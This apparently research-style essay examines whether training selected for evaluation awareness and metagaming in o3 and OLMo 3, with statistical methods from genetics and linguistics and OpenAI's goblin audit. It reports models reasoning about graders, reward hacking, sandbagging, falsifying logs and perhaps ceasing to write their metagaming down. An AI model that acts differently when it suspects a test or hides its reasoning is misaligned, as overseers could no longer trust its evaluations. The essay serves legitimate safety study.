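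Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that successful reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader, remained very rare across the training environments. This counts against the simplest account of selection, in which metagaming spread because it helped the model cheat. Metagaming could still have helped the model earn more reward honestly, for example if guessing what hidden tests would check led it to write better code. Some successful cheating may also have gone undetected, since the report covers only what the developers observed.

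### When the words change meaning

A judge with fixed instructions doesn't measure the same thing at every checkpoint if the model's language changes, as o3's did during training. Words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in the run. Later they became more common and more often referred to something outside the task's scenario, such as whoever or whatever was grading the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to notice this. In the same tests, the model used "Redwood" (apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research) more often than "OpenAI" to refer to things loosely connected with deception, evaluation or alignment.

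Suppose a judge catches 90% of passages that mention a grader plainly but only 50% of those that call it "the watchers". If the true rate rises from 10% to 30%, and the share of these passages using the odd vocabulary goes from none to half, the measured rate rises from 9% to 21%, which is 12 points instead of 20. A judge that tends to misread strange passages as being about a grader would instead exaggerate the rise if strange passages became more common.

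The study partly addresses the problem by tracking what four of these words refer to at each checkpoint and by comparing a general metagaming grader with measures designed for particular tests. In Log Falsification, for example, both rose. Having people label a sample of outputs without knowing which checkpoint they came from would also help, because it would show the judge's error rate early and late in training.

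Evaluation awareness may also be the wrong thing to count. Schoen and Nitishinskaya adjusted the model's internal activations along a direction meant to separate "evaluation" from "deployment". Depending on the test, this made the model's actions more or less aligned, and in some cases adjusting them either way removed misaligned actions. They conclude that this distinction is probably not the right concept for this model. If so, the rise from 2% to 20.6% measures one visible consequence of whatever changed.

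### What is missing from the o3 evidence

The checks are strong evidence that the rise is real, and because it happened within one stretch of training, they also support a training effect. But OpenAI hasn't published a control run with a different reward, which would test for a signal effect. It also hasn't published the rewards of training outputs with and without metagaming on the same problem, so outsiders can't tell whether outputs with metagaming received more reward than the average for their prompt.

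Schoen and Nitishinskaya note that metagaming also increased in more recent training runs and in an experiment that gave safety-trained models more capability training. They did not study that experiment in depth. Each additional run that shows a rise makes drift a less likely explanation, but optimiser bias could produce a rise in every run that uses a similar update rule.

Their hypothesis that training "might convergently select" for metagaming rests on the argument that metagaming "may be broadly useful for achieving high reward". Researchers have since tested this hypothesis more directly by changing o3 checkpoints' beliefs about the grader.

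Rates changed differently across tests after the capability training, which makes it even harder to generalise about selection. By the time OpenAI released o3, after alignment training, metagaming in Log Falsification had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% of outputs and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. In Impossible Coding Task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In Sandbagging QA it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Measuring only one of these tests would have given a misleading picture of the later training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the steep fall in Log Falsification occurred because the model learned to act well for good reasons or because it stopped writing its metagaming down.

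### Evaluation awareness through the stages of OLMo 3

The OLMo 3 study grew out of *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom from the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute. They ran open models on about 19 benchmarks and used a language model to flag outputs where the reasoning mentioned a possible test. It flagged about 3–6% of outputs, and in these the models refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often than in the others. Newer models mentioned a possible test more often than older ones.

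Aranguri and Bloom were also the first to report the near-doubling between the two OLMo 32B Think models. Bharadwaj and Kirk started from that result. In June 2026 they applied the same judge and rubric to checkpoints from every stage of OLMo 3's training. Their 444 prompts consisted of 100 from each of four collections of harmful or adversarial requests (Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA) and 44 from AgentHarm, which tests misuse of AI agents. The table shows their measurements alongside what they found in the training data.

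| Stage | Checkpoints | Evaluation awareness | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Five, from step 0 to step 656,000 | About 1.2% of reasoning texts at the end | Not examined |
| SFT | Several | High, with a mild decline during the stage | 21% of example answers to safety prompts |
| DPO | One | Much lower | 8% of preferred answers and 1.6% of rejected ones |
| RLVR | Ten, from step 50 to step 2,300 | Up about 1.5 times on average | Outputs unreleased |

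The rate of verbalised evaluation awareness rises after SFT, falls after DPO and rises again during RLVR, so whether training appears to have raised it depends on which two checkpoints are compared. The rate is higher in the final model than at the end of pretraining, but that increase can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the model already verbalised awareness often after SFT, whose example answers contained plenty of it. RLVR began from the low point after DPO.

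There is another possible explanation for the rise during RLVR. The model learned to verbalise awareness during SFT, and DPO may have suppressed this behaviour without erasing it. Almost any further updates might then have partly undone the suppression. The reward need not have favoured the behaviour, only allowed it to return. Nobody has tested this explanation on OLMo 3. A control run with an uninformative reward would be a good test.

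### Changes in format

Behaviour is awkward to measure during pretraining because a base model has not learned to follow instructions. Bharadwaj and Kirk used a template to prompt the pretraining checkpoints for reasoning followed by an answer, but many outputs did not follow it. The share of outputs with a complete reasoning section rose from zero at the first checkpoint to 68% at the last.

The rate was calculated in two ways, once over all outputs and once over only those with complete reasoning. This matters because a judge can't find evaluation awareness in reasoning that isn't there. If 1.2% of reasoning texts show awareness at every checkpoint, the rate over all outputs will still climb from zero to about 0.8% as the model learns the format. In this case both rates are tiny, and during pretraining the model mainly got better at following the template.

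Dhoot ran into a more serious version of the problem while tracing a different behaviour through four OLMo 3 checkpoints. He planted a wrong answer in the information attached to each of 100 exam questions and sampled 20 outputs per question. Among the outputs that gave the planted answer, he measured how often the reasoning concealed that answer's influence. The base model had the highest concealment rate, but this does not necessarily mean it was the least honest. When he inspected its "concealing" outputs, 85% were long rambles that often just repeated the question, 9% gave the answer before any reasoning, and 6% contained no reasoning.

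Concealment then fell to 43% after SFT, the largest change that Dhoot measured, but the rates alone don't show why. Much of the drop must have come from SFT teaching the model to write coherent reasoning before an answer. Some may also have come from the SFT examples teaching it to be open about hints, since after SFT the model often pointed out the planted answer and then gave in to it.

Bharadwaj and Kirk's pretraining series ends at around 1%, but the base model appears to be near 15% at the start of SFT. *Olmo 3* describes two stages between these measurements. In midtraining, the developers included instruction data and written reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. In the long-context stage, they trained it on longer documents mixed with more of the midtraining data. A reader informally reran the measurement on the intermediate checkpoints and found most of the jump in the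 long-context stage. If this is right, part of the rise happened before any post-training, and SFT accounts for less of it than the main comparison suggests.

### Three more weeks of RLVR

Across the ten RLVR checkpoints, evaluation awareness rose by 2–2.5 times on Fortress and by about 1.5 times on average across the five benchmarks. It didn't rise at every step, but its ups and downs roughly coincided across benchmarks. Bharadwaj and Kirk interpret this as a sign of one shared propensity that each benchmark triggers to a different degree. Drift would produce the same pattern, because all five benchmarks test the same weights, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than five independent results would be.

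The two released models come from a single training run. *Olmo 3* reports that the developers stopped at 750 steps for the first release, then continued the run to 2,300 steps with further passes over the same reinforcement-learning data. The two sets of weights differ only by those 1,550 additional steps, so if the measurement is sound, the extra training caused the increase.

A rise across checkpoints doesn't by itself show that the training signal selected the behaviour, because the effects of clipping and chance, and repeated exposure to the same prompts, also accumulate as a run gets longer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which studied the smaller 7B models in the family, reports that their RLVR stage had no KL penalty, a term that discourages a model from moving far from its starting point. Without this penalty, changes unrelated to the reward can build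 up more.

*Olmo 3* reports that other scores also changed over the same 1,550 steps. The score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Any change in the model's reasoning that helped with the rewarded tasks could have increased evaluation awareness as a side effect.

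*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* distinguishes two kinds of verbalised awareness in the open model Qwen3-32B. The model may reason that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, or that the user is testing its boundaries. On Fortress prompts, outputs with the first kind complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often than outputs with the second. A single rate of verbalised awareness therefore combines two behaviours associated with different rates of compliance with harmful requests. If the first kind grew during OLMo 3's training, that would point to instruction-following tasks as the source, whereas growth in the second kind would need another explanation. Counting the two kinds separately at each checkpoint would take little work, since Bharadwaj and Kirk have released their outputs.

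The more important next step is to find out whether outputs with evaluation awareness earned more reward in training than other outputs to the same prompt. Researchers need the outputs that the model wrote during RLVR and the rewards they received, which the developers have not released. Bharadwaj and Kirk could examine what SFT and DPO taught by reading the example answers, but in RLVR the model writes its own answers, so the prompts alone are little evidence of what the updates reinforced. Sampling new outputs from the saved checkpoints and scoring them would be a partial substitute, because it would estimate the reward gap at those checkpoints but could not recover the outputs that drove the updates between them.

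The family also contains models that might serve as rough comparison runs. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* describes 7B models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with separate versions for maths, code, instruction-following and a general mix. If evaluation awareness rose in only one version, that would narrow down its source. But the versions differ in both prompts and rewards, so a difference between them would not show whether the prompts or the rewards were responsible.

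### The fall after DPO

The most surprising result came from the DPO stage, where the rate of verbalised evaluation awareness fell sharply even though the training data seem to favour it. The DPO data include the same 6,735 safety prompts on which 21% of the SFT answers verbalised evaluation awareness, and Bharadwaj and Kirk ran their judge on the DPO answers too. The rate was 8% in the preferred answers, which Qwen3-32B wrote, and 1.6% in the rejected answers, which the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote.

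Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the absolute rate is what matters. In SFT, the model learned from examples in which 21% of answers showed awareness. In DPO it was still learning from many preferred answers, but only 8% of these showed awareness, so it probably learned to show it less often.

This would be a good explanation if the stage had been more SFT. A model that imitates answers moves towards the rate in those answers, so replacing examples at 21% with examples at 8% should lower its rate. DPO works differently, as a simplified case shows. Suppose that evaluation awareness is the only feature in which answers differ. Let r be the model's rate before DPO and p its rate afterwards. Let c be the share of pairs in which only the preferred answer shows awareness, and d the share in which only the rejected answer does. Pairs in which both answers show it, or neither does, have no effect,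 because the two answers are then identical in the only respect that counts. The DPO objective is at its best when

log-odds of p = log-odds of r + (1/β) × log(c/d)

where β is a positive setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The rate rises whenever c is larger than d, whatever r was. The difference c − d always equals the rate in preferred answers minus the rate in rejected ones, which here is 8% − 1.6%, or 6.4 points. So the simplified model predicts a rise. The 21% in the SFT answers doesn't enter into it. Most of the preferred answers without awareness drop out as well, because the rejected answers paired with them usually lack it too.

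OLMo 3's developers relied on this feature of DPO when they designed the stage. *Olmo 3* reports that further SFT on answers from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, whereas pairing the same kind of answers with poorer ones improved it. The developers believe that what a preference pair teaches depends mainly on the difference between its two answers. An explanation based on the preferred answers alone conflicts with that principle.

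Something else must have outweighed the difference in evaluation awareness. DPO reinforces whole answers, and a 32B model's answers differ from a 0.6B model's in many ways. One possibility is that some of the qualities DPO favoured may discourage the model from speculating about tests in its own writing. Dhoot noticed that OLMo 3 often voiced doubts in its reasoning after SFT but stopped doing so after DPO, which would fit this explanation. Sentences such as "maybe this is a test" could have disappeared with the other doubts, which would be correlated selection against the behaviour.

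The cause may instead lie in other prompts. *Olmo 3* lists about 11,900 safety prompts for DPO, out of roughly 200,000 pairs at the 7B size, or about 6% of the data. The rest cover maths, code, chat and other subjects. Training on them could have changed shared weights in ways that lowered evaluation awareness on harmful requests, even if the safety pairs raised it.

DPO also constrains only the relative probability of the two answers. Both can become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, and the model then shifts towards answers that appear in neither set. The data would not show how much evaluation awareness those answers contain.

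The datasets also don't match the checkpoints in model size, because Bharadwaj and Kirk measured 32B models but analysed the 7B model's datasets. *Olmo 3* lists separate datasets for the two sizes. For SFT this probably makes little difference, because the two sets have nearly the same number of prompts overall and similar numbers of safety prompts (about 90,000 and 86,000). The DPO figures of 8% and 1.6% should be checked on the 32B pairs before anyone relies on them heavily.

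*Olmo 3* describes the final SFT model as a weighted average of two checkpoints from runs with different learning rates. If the SFT measurements follow only one of those runs, the averaging happened after the last SFT measurement and before DPO, and could also account for some of the drop. Bharadwaj and Kirk have only one DPO checkpoint, so they can't say whether the drop was gradual or sudden. They are trying to repeat the stage with intermediate checkpoints.

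Whatever its cause, the DPO result is a reason not to infer selection from a correlation with the training signal. On the prompts examined, the signal was positively associated with evaluation awareness, yet the rate of evaluation awareness fell. It must also be possible for the rate to rise when the association is negative, so a rise during RLVR is poor evidence that outputs with evaluation awareness earned more reward.

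### Refusals on the same prompt

Bharadwaj and Kirk also asked whether evaluation awareness makes the model refuse harmful requests more often. A simple comparison of outputs with and without awareness would exaggerate the effect, because the prompts that make the model think of a test are often ones it would refuse anyway.

Suppose a model produces equal numbers of outputs for two prompts. The first is a blatant request for help with a crime, which the model refuses 90% of the time, showing evaluation awareness in 40% of outputs. The second is an ambiguous request, which it refuses 20% of the time, showing awareness in 5% of outputs. Awareness makes no difference to refusals on either prompt. But when the outputs are pooled, the refusal rate is 82% for those with awareness and 47% for those without. This 35-point gap arises entirely because a larger share of the outputs with awareness come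 from the first prompt.

To avoid this, Bharadwaj and Kirk used only Fortress prompts that produced both kinds of output at a given checkpoint, and compared refusals within each prompt. The remaining gap was positive but modest. It showed no clear trend during SFT and broadly increased over RLVR, though it varied a lot between checkpoints.

Part of that variation probably comes from how few prompts qualify. If a prompt has a 5% chance of producing evaluation awareness in any one output, a sample of eight outputs has only about a one in three chance of containing an example. As the rate rises during RLVR, more prompts qualify, and the new ones may have larger or smaller gaps than those that qualified earlier. The average gap could therefore grow even if the gap on each prompt stayed constant. Tracking a fixed set of prompts across checkpoints, with many more outputs per prompt, would show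 whether the gap grows on individual prompts.

Outputs from the same prompt also differ in other ways, such as how long or how cautiously the model reasoned before it answered. Heidari and colleagues describe conflicting evidence from experiments that manipulate the awareness directly. Aranguri and Bloom found that the awareness increased refusals in the open model Kimi K2.5, while another group found that it had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models.

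Even if evaluation awareness caused refusals, that would be evidence about selection only if RLVR rewarded refusing. Evaluation awareness could then have increased reward by prompting refusals on harmful requests. If refusals did not affect the reward, the growing gap is evidence of how the behaviour's consequences changed during training, but not of why the behaviour became more common.

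## Statistics: what a rising series can and cannot rule out

A behaviour's measured rate can rise by chance because of which outputs the model happened to write, which prompts and checkpoints the researchers chose, or how the training run happened to go. The usual error bars cover only the outputs and sometimes the prompts. Chance variation between training runs is harder to measure and often matters more.

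### Outputs, prompts and checkpoints

Suppose a checkpoint's true rate is 5% and a judge reads 200 independent outputs. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200), or about 1.5 percentage points. Measured this way, two checkpoints with the same true rate would typically differ by about 2 points.

Outputs to the same prompt are not independent, because some prompts bring out the behaviour far more than others. If there are m outputs per prompt and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective number of samples is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With eight outputs for each of 100 prompts and a ρ of 0.43, the 800 outputs are equivalent to about 200 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites work by Miller in which accounting for this correlation more than tripled the standard errors.

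Using the same prompts at both checkpoints cancels out each prompt's general tendency to bring out the behaviour. The size of the change can still vary from prompt to prompt, so a rise on one set of prompts may not hold on another.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. If ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 5% and each measurement has a standard error of 1.5 points, the highest reading will exceed the lowest by about 4.7 points on average. A researcher who picked those two could report that the rate had almost tripled, from 2.6% to 7.4%. It is safer to compare the average of the first few checkpoints with the average of the last few. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, found that averaging over a model's intermediate checkpoints gave consistent improvements.

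None of this could explain the rise from 2% to 20.6% in o3. Even with only 200 effective samples at each end, the difference would be about six standard errors.

### Ten checkpoints of one run

Each update starts from the weights that the previous one left. If an unlucky batch raises the rate of a behaviour by a percentage point, later checkpoints keep that increase unless something reverses it. If the rate changes only through random drift, it therefore follows a random walk, in which each reading is the last one plus a random change. If a checkpoint is saved after each of ten equal stretches of training, checkpoints 9 and 10 share the random changes from the first nine stretches, so the correlation between them is about 0.95.

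Random walks often look like trends. A straight line fitted to ten independent, trendless readings accounts for about 11% of their variation on average. For ten successive readings from a trendless random walk, it accounts for about 60% of the variation pooled across many walks. In nearly one walk in five, all nine later readings are above the first. An ordinary regression treats the ten checkpoints as independent, so it will often show a significant trend when the series is only a random walk.

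Plots of a model's weights can mislead in a similar way. Researchers often plot the path of the weights during training along only the few directions in which they varied most. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in a few directions and traces a smooth curve when plotted along them. In two image classifiers they trained, the variance was spread across directions much as it is in a random walk with a steady drift. A smooth path through the weights is therefore poor evidence that the reward directed the change.

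### The frequency increment test

Population geneticists have a similar problem when they try to tell whether a version of a gene spread through selection or chance. Chance alone can produce large changes in a small population, and the population's size is often unknown. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, showed that a standard test finds selection too often in these circumstances, in some simulations 50 times as often as it should. One of their replacements, the frequency increment test, is simple enough to do by hand.

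It rescales each change in the frequency p:

Y = (new p − old p) / √(2 × old p × (1 − old p) × elapsed time)

Under drift, random changes tend to be larger when p is near 50% and when more time has passed. Dividing by the square root puts all the changes on one scale. If only drift is at work, the values of Y are roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a variance that depends on the unknown population size. An ordinary t-test then checks whether their mean differs from zero. The test estimates the strength of drift from the spread of the values, so it doesn't need the population size. It requires at least three time points, because two give only one change, which has no spread.

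In an invented example, a behaviour's rate is 2%, 5%, 8%, 14% and 20% at five checkpoints spaced one unit of time apart.

| Change | Rise | √(2p(1 − p)) | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 0.03 | 0.198 | 0.152 |
| 5% to 8% | 0.03 | 0.308 | 0.097 |
| 8% to 14% | 0.06 | 0.384 | 0.156 |
| 14% to 20% | 0.06 | 0.491 | 0.122 |

The mean of Y is 0.132 and its standard deviation is 0.0275, so the standard error is 0.0275/√4 = 0.0138 and t is about 9.6, with three degrees of freedom. If drift were the only cause, a value this far from zero would occur about 0.2% of the time. Four changes are enough for this result because they are so similar in size. Drift strong enough to produce rises this large would usually have produced some falls, or some much smaller rises, among the four.

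### What the test leaves open

Rejecting drift does not show that the training signal caused the rise, because optimiser bias, such as Fabbricatore and Palyulin's mutation-like push towards 50%, also moves a rate in one direction. The test also does not separate direct from correlated selection. Feder and colleagues designed it to detect selection on the gene they measured or on another gene completely linked to it, so it could reject drift as easily for a useless sentence that always accompanied careful work as for a useful one.

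Training also breaks several of the test's assumptions. The test requires successive changes to be independent, but momentum carries the direction of one update into the next, and repeated passes over the same prompts can push the weights the same way each time. It also requires the strength of drift to be constant, but developers often change the learning rate during a run.

The rescaling may also be wrong. Dividing by √(2p(1 − p)) suits the natural policy gradient, for which Fabbricatore and Palyulin found random changes with a variance proportional to p(1 − p). With the ordinary gradient, in the same two-option model, every change in the rate shrinks by a further factor proportional to p(1 − p), so drift is much weaker while the behaviour is rare. If we also divide the changes in the invented series by this factor, the first becomes more than three times as large as any other. The wider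 spread lowers t from 9.6 to 2.1 and raises the p-value from 0.002 to 0.12, so the same five rates no longer rule out drift. The right rescaling for a large network trained with a modern optimiser is unknown.

Measurement error tends to make the test miss selection. An overestimate at one checkpoint makes the change before it too large and the change after it too small, which widens the spread. Feder and colleagues found that small samples made the test too cautious. When they applied it to viruses that had evolved at high temperatures, using samples of ten or fewer, it detected selection in only one series, although most of the mutations were probably beneficial. The test also loses power when selection is so strong that a gene takes over between two measurements. Failing to reject drift is therefore weak evidence that drift was responsible.

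Nishino (2013), in *Detecting Selection Using Time-Series Data of Allele Frequencies*, accounts for changes in population size by tracking other, independent genes, whose changes in frequency show how strong drift was in each period. For a language model, one could similarly measure many unrelated behaviours at the same checkpoints and test whether evaluation awareness changed more than they did. This comparison would be rougher than in genetics, because behaviours share weights and training may have selected some of the reference behaviours too.

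### The test applied to English verbs

Linguists have tried the test outside biology. In *Evolutionary forces in language change* (2016), an early version of a paper in *Nature*, Ahern, Newberry and colleagues applied it to counts of the regular and irregular past tenses of 36 verbs in two centuries of American English. The test rejected drift for six verbs, four of which had moved towards the irregular form, such as from "sneaked" to "snuck". It could not reject drift for the change from "spilt" to "spilled", which others had described as regularisation. The researchers also simulated drift and found that grouping the results into time periods turned a jagged random path into the smooth S-shaped curve that linguists often accept as a sign of selection.

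*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the years. Most flagged between three and seven verbs as selected, about as many as the original, but not always the same verbs. "Sneak" was flagged in almost every analysis that varied the length of the periods to even out the number of examples, and in none that used periods of equal length. In the paper's simulations, grouping the data raised the number of false positives, and with only ten periods the test often missed very strong selection. The counts could also mix different uses of a word. Later examples of "spilt", for instance, were mostly adjectives, as in "spilt milk". o3's changing vocabulary poses the same problem.

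Choosing which checkpoints to measure is a similar decision. Leaving out the third reading of the invented series raises the original p-value from 0.002 to 0.02. Karjus and colleagues recommend reporting whether the result changes under other choices. They think the test may be good enough to reveal general tendencies across many series, but advise much more care when a conclusion depends on one. A conclusion about whether training selected evaluation awareness in a particular model depends on one series, or at best a few.

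### Repeating the run

Researchers can measure drift more directly by repeating the training run with different seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights or the order of the data. Each run's change from start to finish is then one independent observation, and a t-test on these changes assumes nothing about how drift accumulates within a run. Feder and colleagues did much the same with yeast, pooling replicates that were each measured at only two time points.

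*The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, an early language model, each trained with a different seed, which made it practical to measure how much results vary between seeds. It also introduced the multi-bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the test examples and the seeds. Resampling only the examples would show how precisely these 25 models had been measured, but not how much a newly trained model might differ from them.

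van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models. Average accuracy followed a similar course in almost every run, and only two of the 50 were clear outliers. Individual answers varied much more. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, different seeds settled at about 0.5. A stable average is therefore compatible with large differences in what each model does on a given prompt.

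Some abilities appear suddenly in one training run and gradually, or not at all, in another. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that results on some tasks split into two clusters across seeds, so whether performance seemed to jump or climb smoothly with model size depended on the seed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found the same kind of randomness during training, using ten seeds for each size of Pythia. An ability may therefore jump between two checkpoints because of chance timing, even if the data and the reward did not change.

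Those are pretraining results. In reinforcement learning, scores that the reward directly targets can vary little between runs. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three GRPO runs whose average scores on six maths benchmarks were 49.5, 50.2 and 50.2. But the spread can depend on the starting model. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO from two starting points that differed in their SFT data, using three seeds for each. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.19 points for one starting point and 1.08 for the other.

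Training does less to constrain a behaviour that the reward ignores, so these figures probably understate how much its rate can vary. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on coding problems whose tests it could pass by cheating, then measured misaligned behaviour in other settings. The misalignment score ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs of the same training recipe. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one method reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation across runs was 28.6 points, and reward hacking increased in about one run in five.

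Jose and Stastny also show how to analyse such results. In four further runs, they first trained the model on documents that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. The scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and all four were higher than any of the original five. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so the one-sided p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Because the run is the unit of analysis, testing the nine models on more prompts could not have made the p-value smaller.

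Comparisons between rewards need repeated runs as well. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained models to decide when to speak in a group conversation. They trained one with a reward for correct decisions and another with an added bonus when the decision depended on the model's reasoning. The two models scored 0.520 and 0.549, a gap no larger than the variation measured between repeat runs with a single reward. A single control run with a random reward could mislead in the same way.

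Suppose the sampling error is 1.5 points and results vary between repeat training runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. The total error for one run is then about 3.4 points. Collecting ten times as many outputs would reduce it to 3.0, but averaging five runs would reduce it to 1.5. How much evaluation awareness varies between repeat runs of o3 or OLMo 3 is unknown. The variation would have to be very large to explain o3's rise of 18.6 points. The rise during OLMo 3's RLVR stage was much smaller and could be due to chance in that single run.

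### Released models as relatives

Released models are often related even though each came from a different run, so comparing many of them, as Aranguri and Bloom did, may not solve the problem.

Suppose six new releases each show more evaluation awareness than the model they replaced. If rises and falls were equally likely and the six cases were independent, the chance of six rises would be 1 in 64. Now suppose three of the releases come from one new base model and three from another, and each group inherited its rise from its base model. Then there are only two independent rises, and the chance of both is 1 in 4.

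Models can be related without sharing a base model. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, as OLMo 3's developers did with answers from DeepSeek-R1. If both models show evaluation awareness, counting them separately partly counts the same case twice. Competing companies may also train on much of the same web text, and recent text contains more discussion of AI tests. This shared text could produce a trend across release dates even if every company used a different reward.

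Biologists have the same problem when they compare species, because closely related species resemble each other through common descent. In 1985 Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences between related species instead, since the changes after two species separated are independent of the changes in other pairs. OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think are such a pair, because one continues the training of the other. One such pair from each of six unrelated families would come much closer to providing six independent observations than six unpaired releases do.

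*Computational Typology* (2025) points out that grouping languages by family is not enough, because it ignores which members of a family are closest to each other. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) infers family trees from vocabulary and estimates how often languages change from one grammatical state to another along the branches. The equivalent for AI models would be to compare how often evaluation awareness rose on branches where developers applied reinforcement learning and on branches where they did not. A higher rate with reinforcement learning would be evidence of a training effect, but not of a signal effect. The comparison would also be difficult, because companies rarely publish the ancestry of their closed models and distillation can give a model several parents.

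### Reporting only what rose

Researchers introduce a further bias when they choose which behaviours to report after seeing which ones rose. Suppose they track 100 unrelated behaviours, none of which training favours, and chance typically shifts each rate by 3 points over a run. The largest rise will be about 7.5 points on average. Someone who reported only that behaviour would appear to have strong evidence of selection. Sampling fresh outputs from the same two checkpoints would confirm the rise, because it did happen in that run, so researchers would need another run to show that it was chance.

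Feder and colleagues describe the same bias in genetics, where researchers may analyse only the genes that reached a high frequency. With language models, the bias can occur even if nobody has compiled a list of 100 behaviours, because people notice habits that have become common, as they did with ChatGPT's goblins, and rarely investigate habits that faded.

Ahern and colleagues took a better approach in their verb study, testing all 36 verbs that met their criteria and reporting the whole distribution of p-values. If drift explained every change, the p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were not. This is evidence that selection affected some of the verbs, even though the later *Nature* paper estimated that about 30% of the rejections of drift at the usual threshold were false. AI developers could likewise choose a list of behaviours before a training run and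 publish every change, including decreases.

The OLMo 3 measurements have a mild form of this problem, because a known rise between two releases from the same run prompted them. The series shows how the increase unfolded, but it isn't independent evidence that such an increase should be expected. The smaller 7B models went through a separate RLVR run, so a rise in those models would be better evidence against chance.

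## Audits: comparing the rewards of outputs with and without the behaviour

If a developer keeps the outputs its model wrote during training and their rewards, it can check directly whether outputs with a behaviour scored higher than outputs without it. OpenAI did this to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins, and traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful style.

### Comparing outputs to the same task

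The developer labels each output by whether it shows the behaviour. Then, for each task, it subtracts the average reward of the outputs without the behaviour from the average reward of those with it. This difference is proportional to the gap a₁ − a₀ in the covariance formula, so a positive value means the reward pushed the behaviour's rate up on that task.

As with refusals in the OLMo 3 study, pooling all the tasks would be misleading, because a request for a fantasy story makes goblins more likely to appear and may also produce answers that score well for playfulness. Only tasks where some outputs contain the word and others don't are useful, and there are few of these when the word is rare. A developer with the records of a long training run can still find plenty, but an outsider with a few hundred samples can't.

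Developers often add together several rewards, such as those for correctness, safety and style. An audit can examine each one separately, but the update depends only on the total. If a style reward gives outputs with a goblin 0.05 more on average, and a concision reward gives them 0.06 less, goblins will become rarer.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. OpenAI says the investigation found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time. *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes phrases that users reported, including "because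 ovens are filthy little goblins".

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations it came from. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so responses with the personality averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as responses without it.

The personality worked through a system prompt that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to use language playfully. OpenAI reasoned sensibly that a broad internet trend would have spread goblins more evenly across conversations. But their concentration under this prompt doesn't show that the personality's reward was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language might make almost any model mention goblins. OpenAI could have measured the prompt's effect by giving it to a checkpoint from before the personality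 training.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

This could explain the goblins in Nerdy conversations, but a third of all mentions came from other conversations. OpenAI therefore tracked the rate of mentions over training both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Although the reward applied only with the prompt, the rate rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the personality training.

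### How much the reward could explain

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number consistent with 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have been positive. If the reward didn't tend to favour creature words and the datasets were independent, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. With more datasets, the same percentage would be even less likely by chance.

Searching many rewards for one that stands out would weaken this evidence. Among 20 rewards with no real tendency, there is nearly a one in four chance that at least one would show a result this strong. But OpenAI already suspected the Nerdy personality from user traffic, so this is not a serious problem here.

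A bigger limitation is that the 76.2% includes every dataset where creature outputs scored higher, whether by a lot or a little. By the covariance formula, with a step size of 0.1 and a constant advantage gap of 0.1, a rare word would become 175% more common in about 100 updates. With a gap of 0.001, the same increase would take about 10,000 updates. The 76.2% is consistent with either gap.

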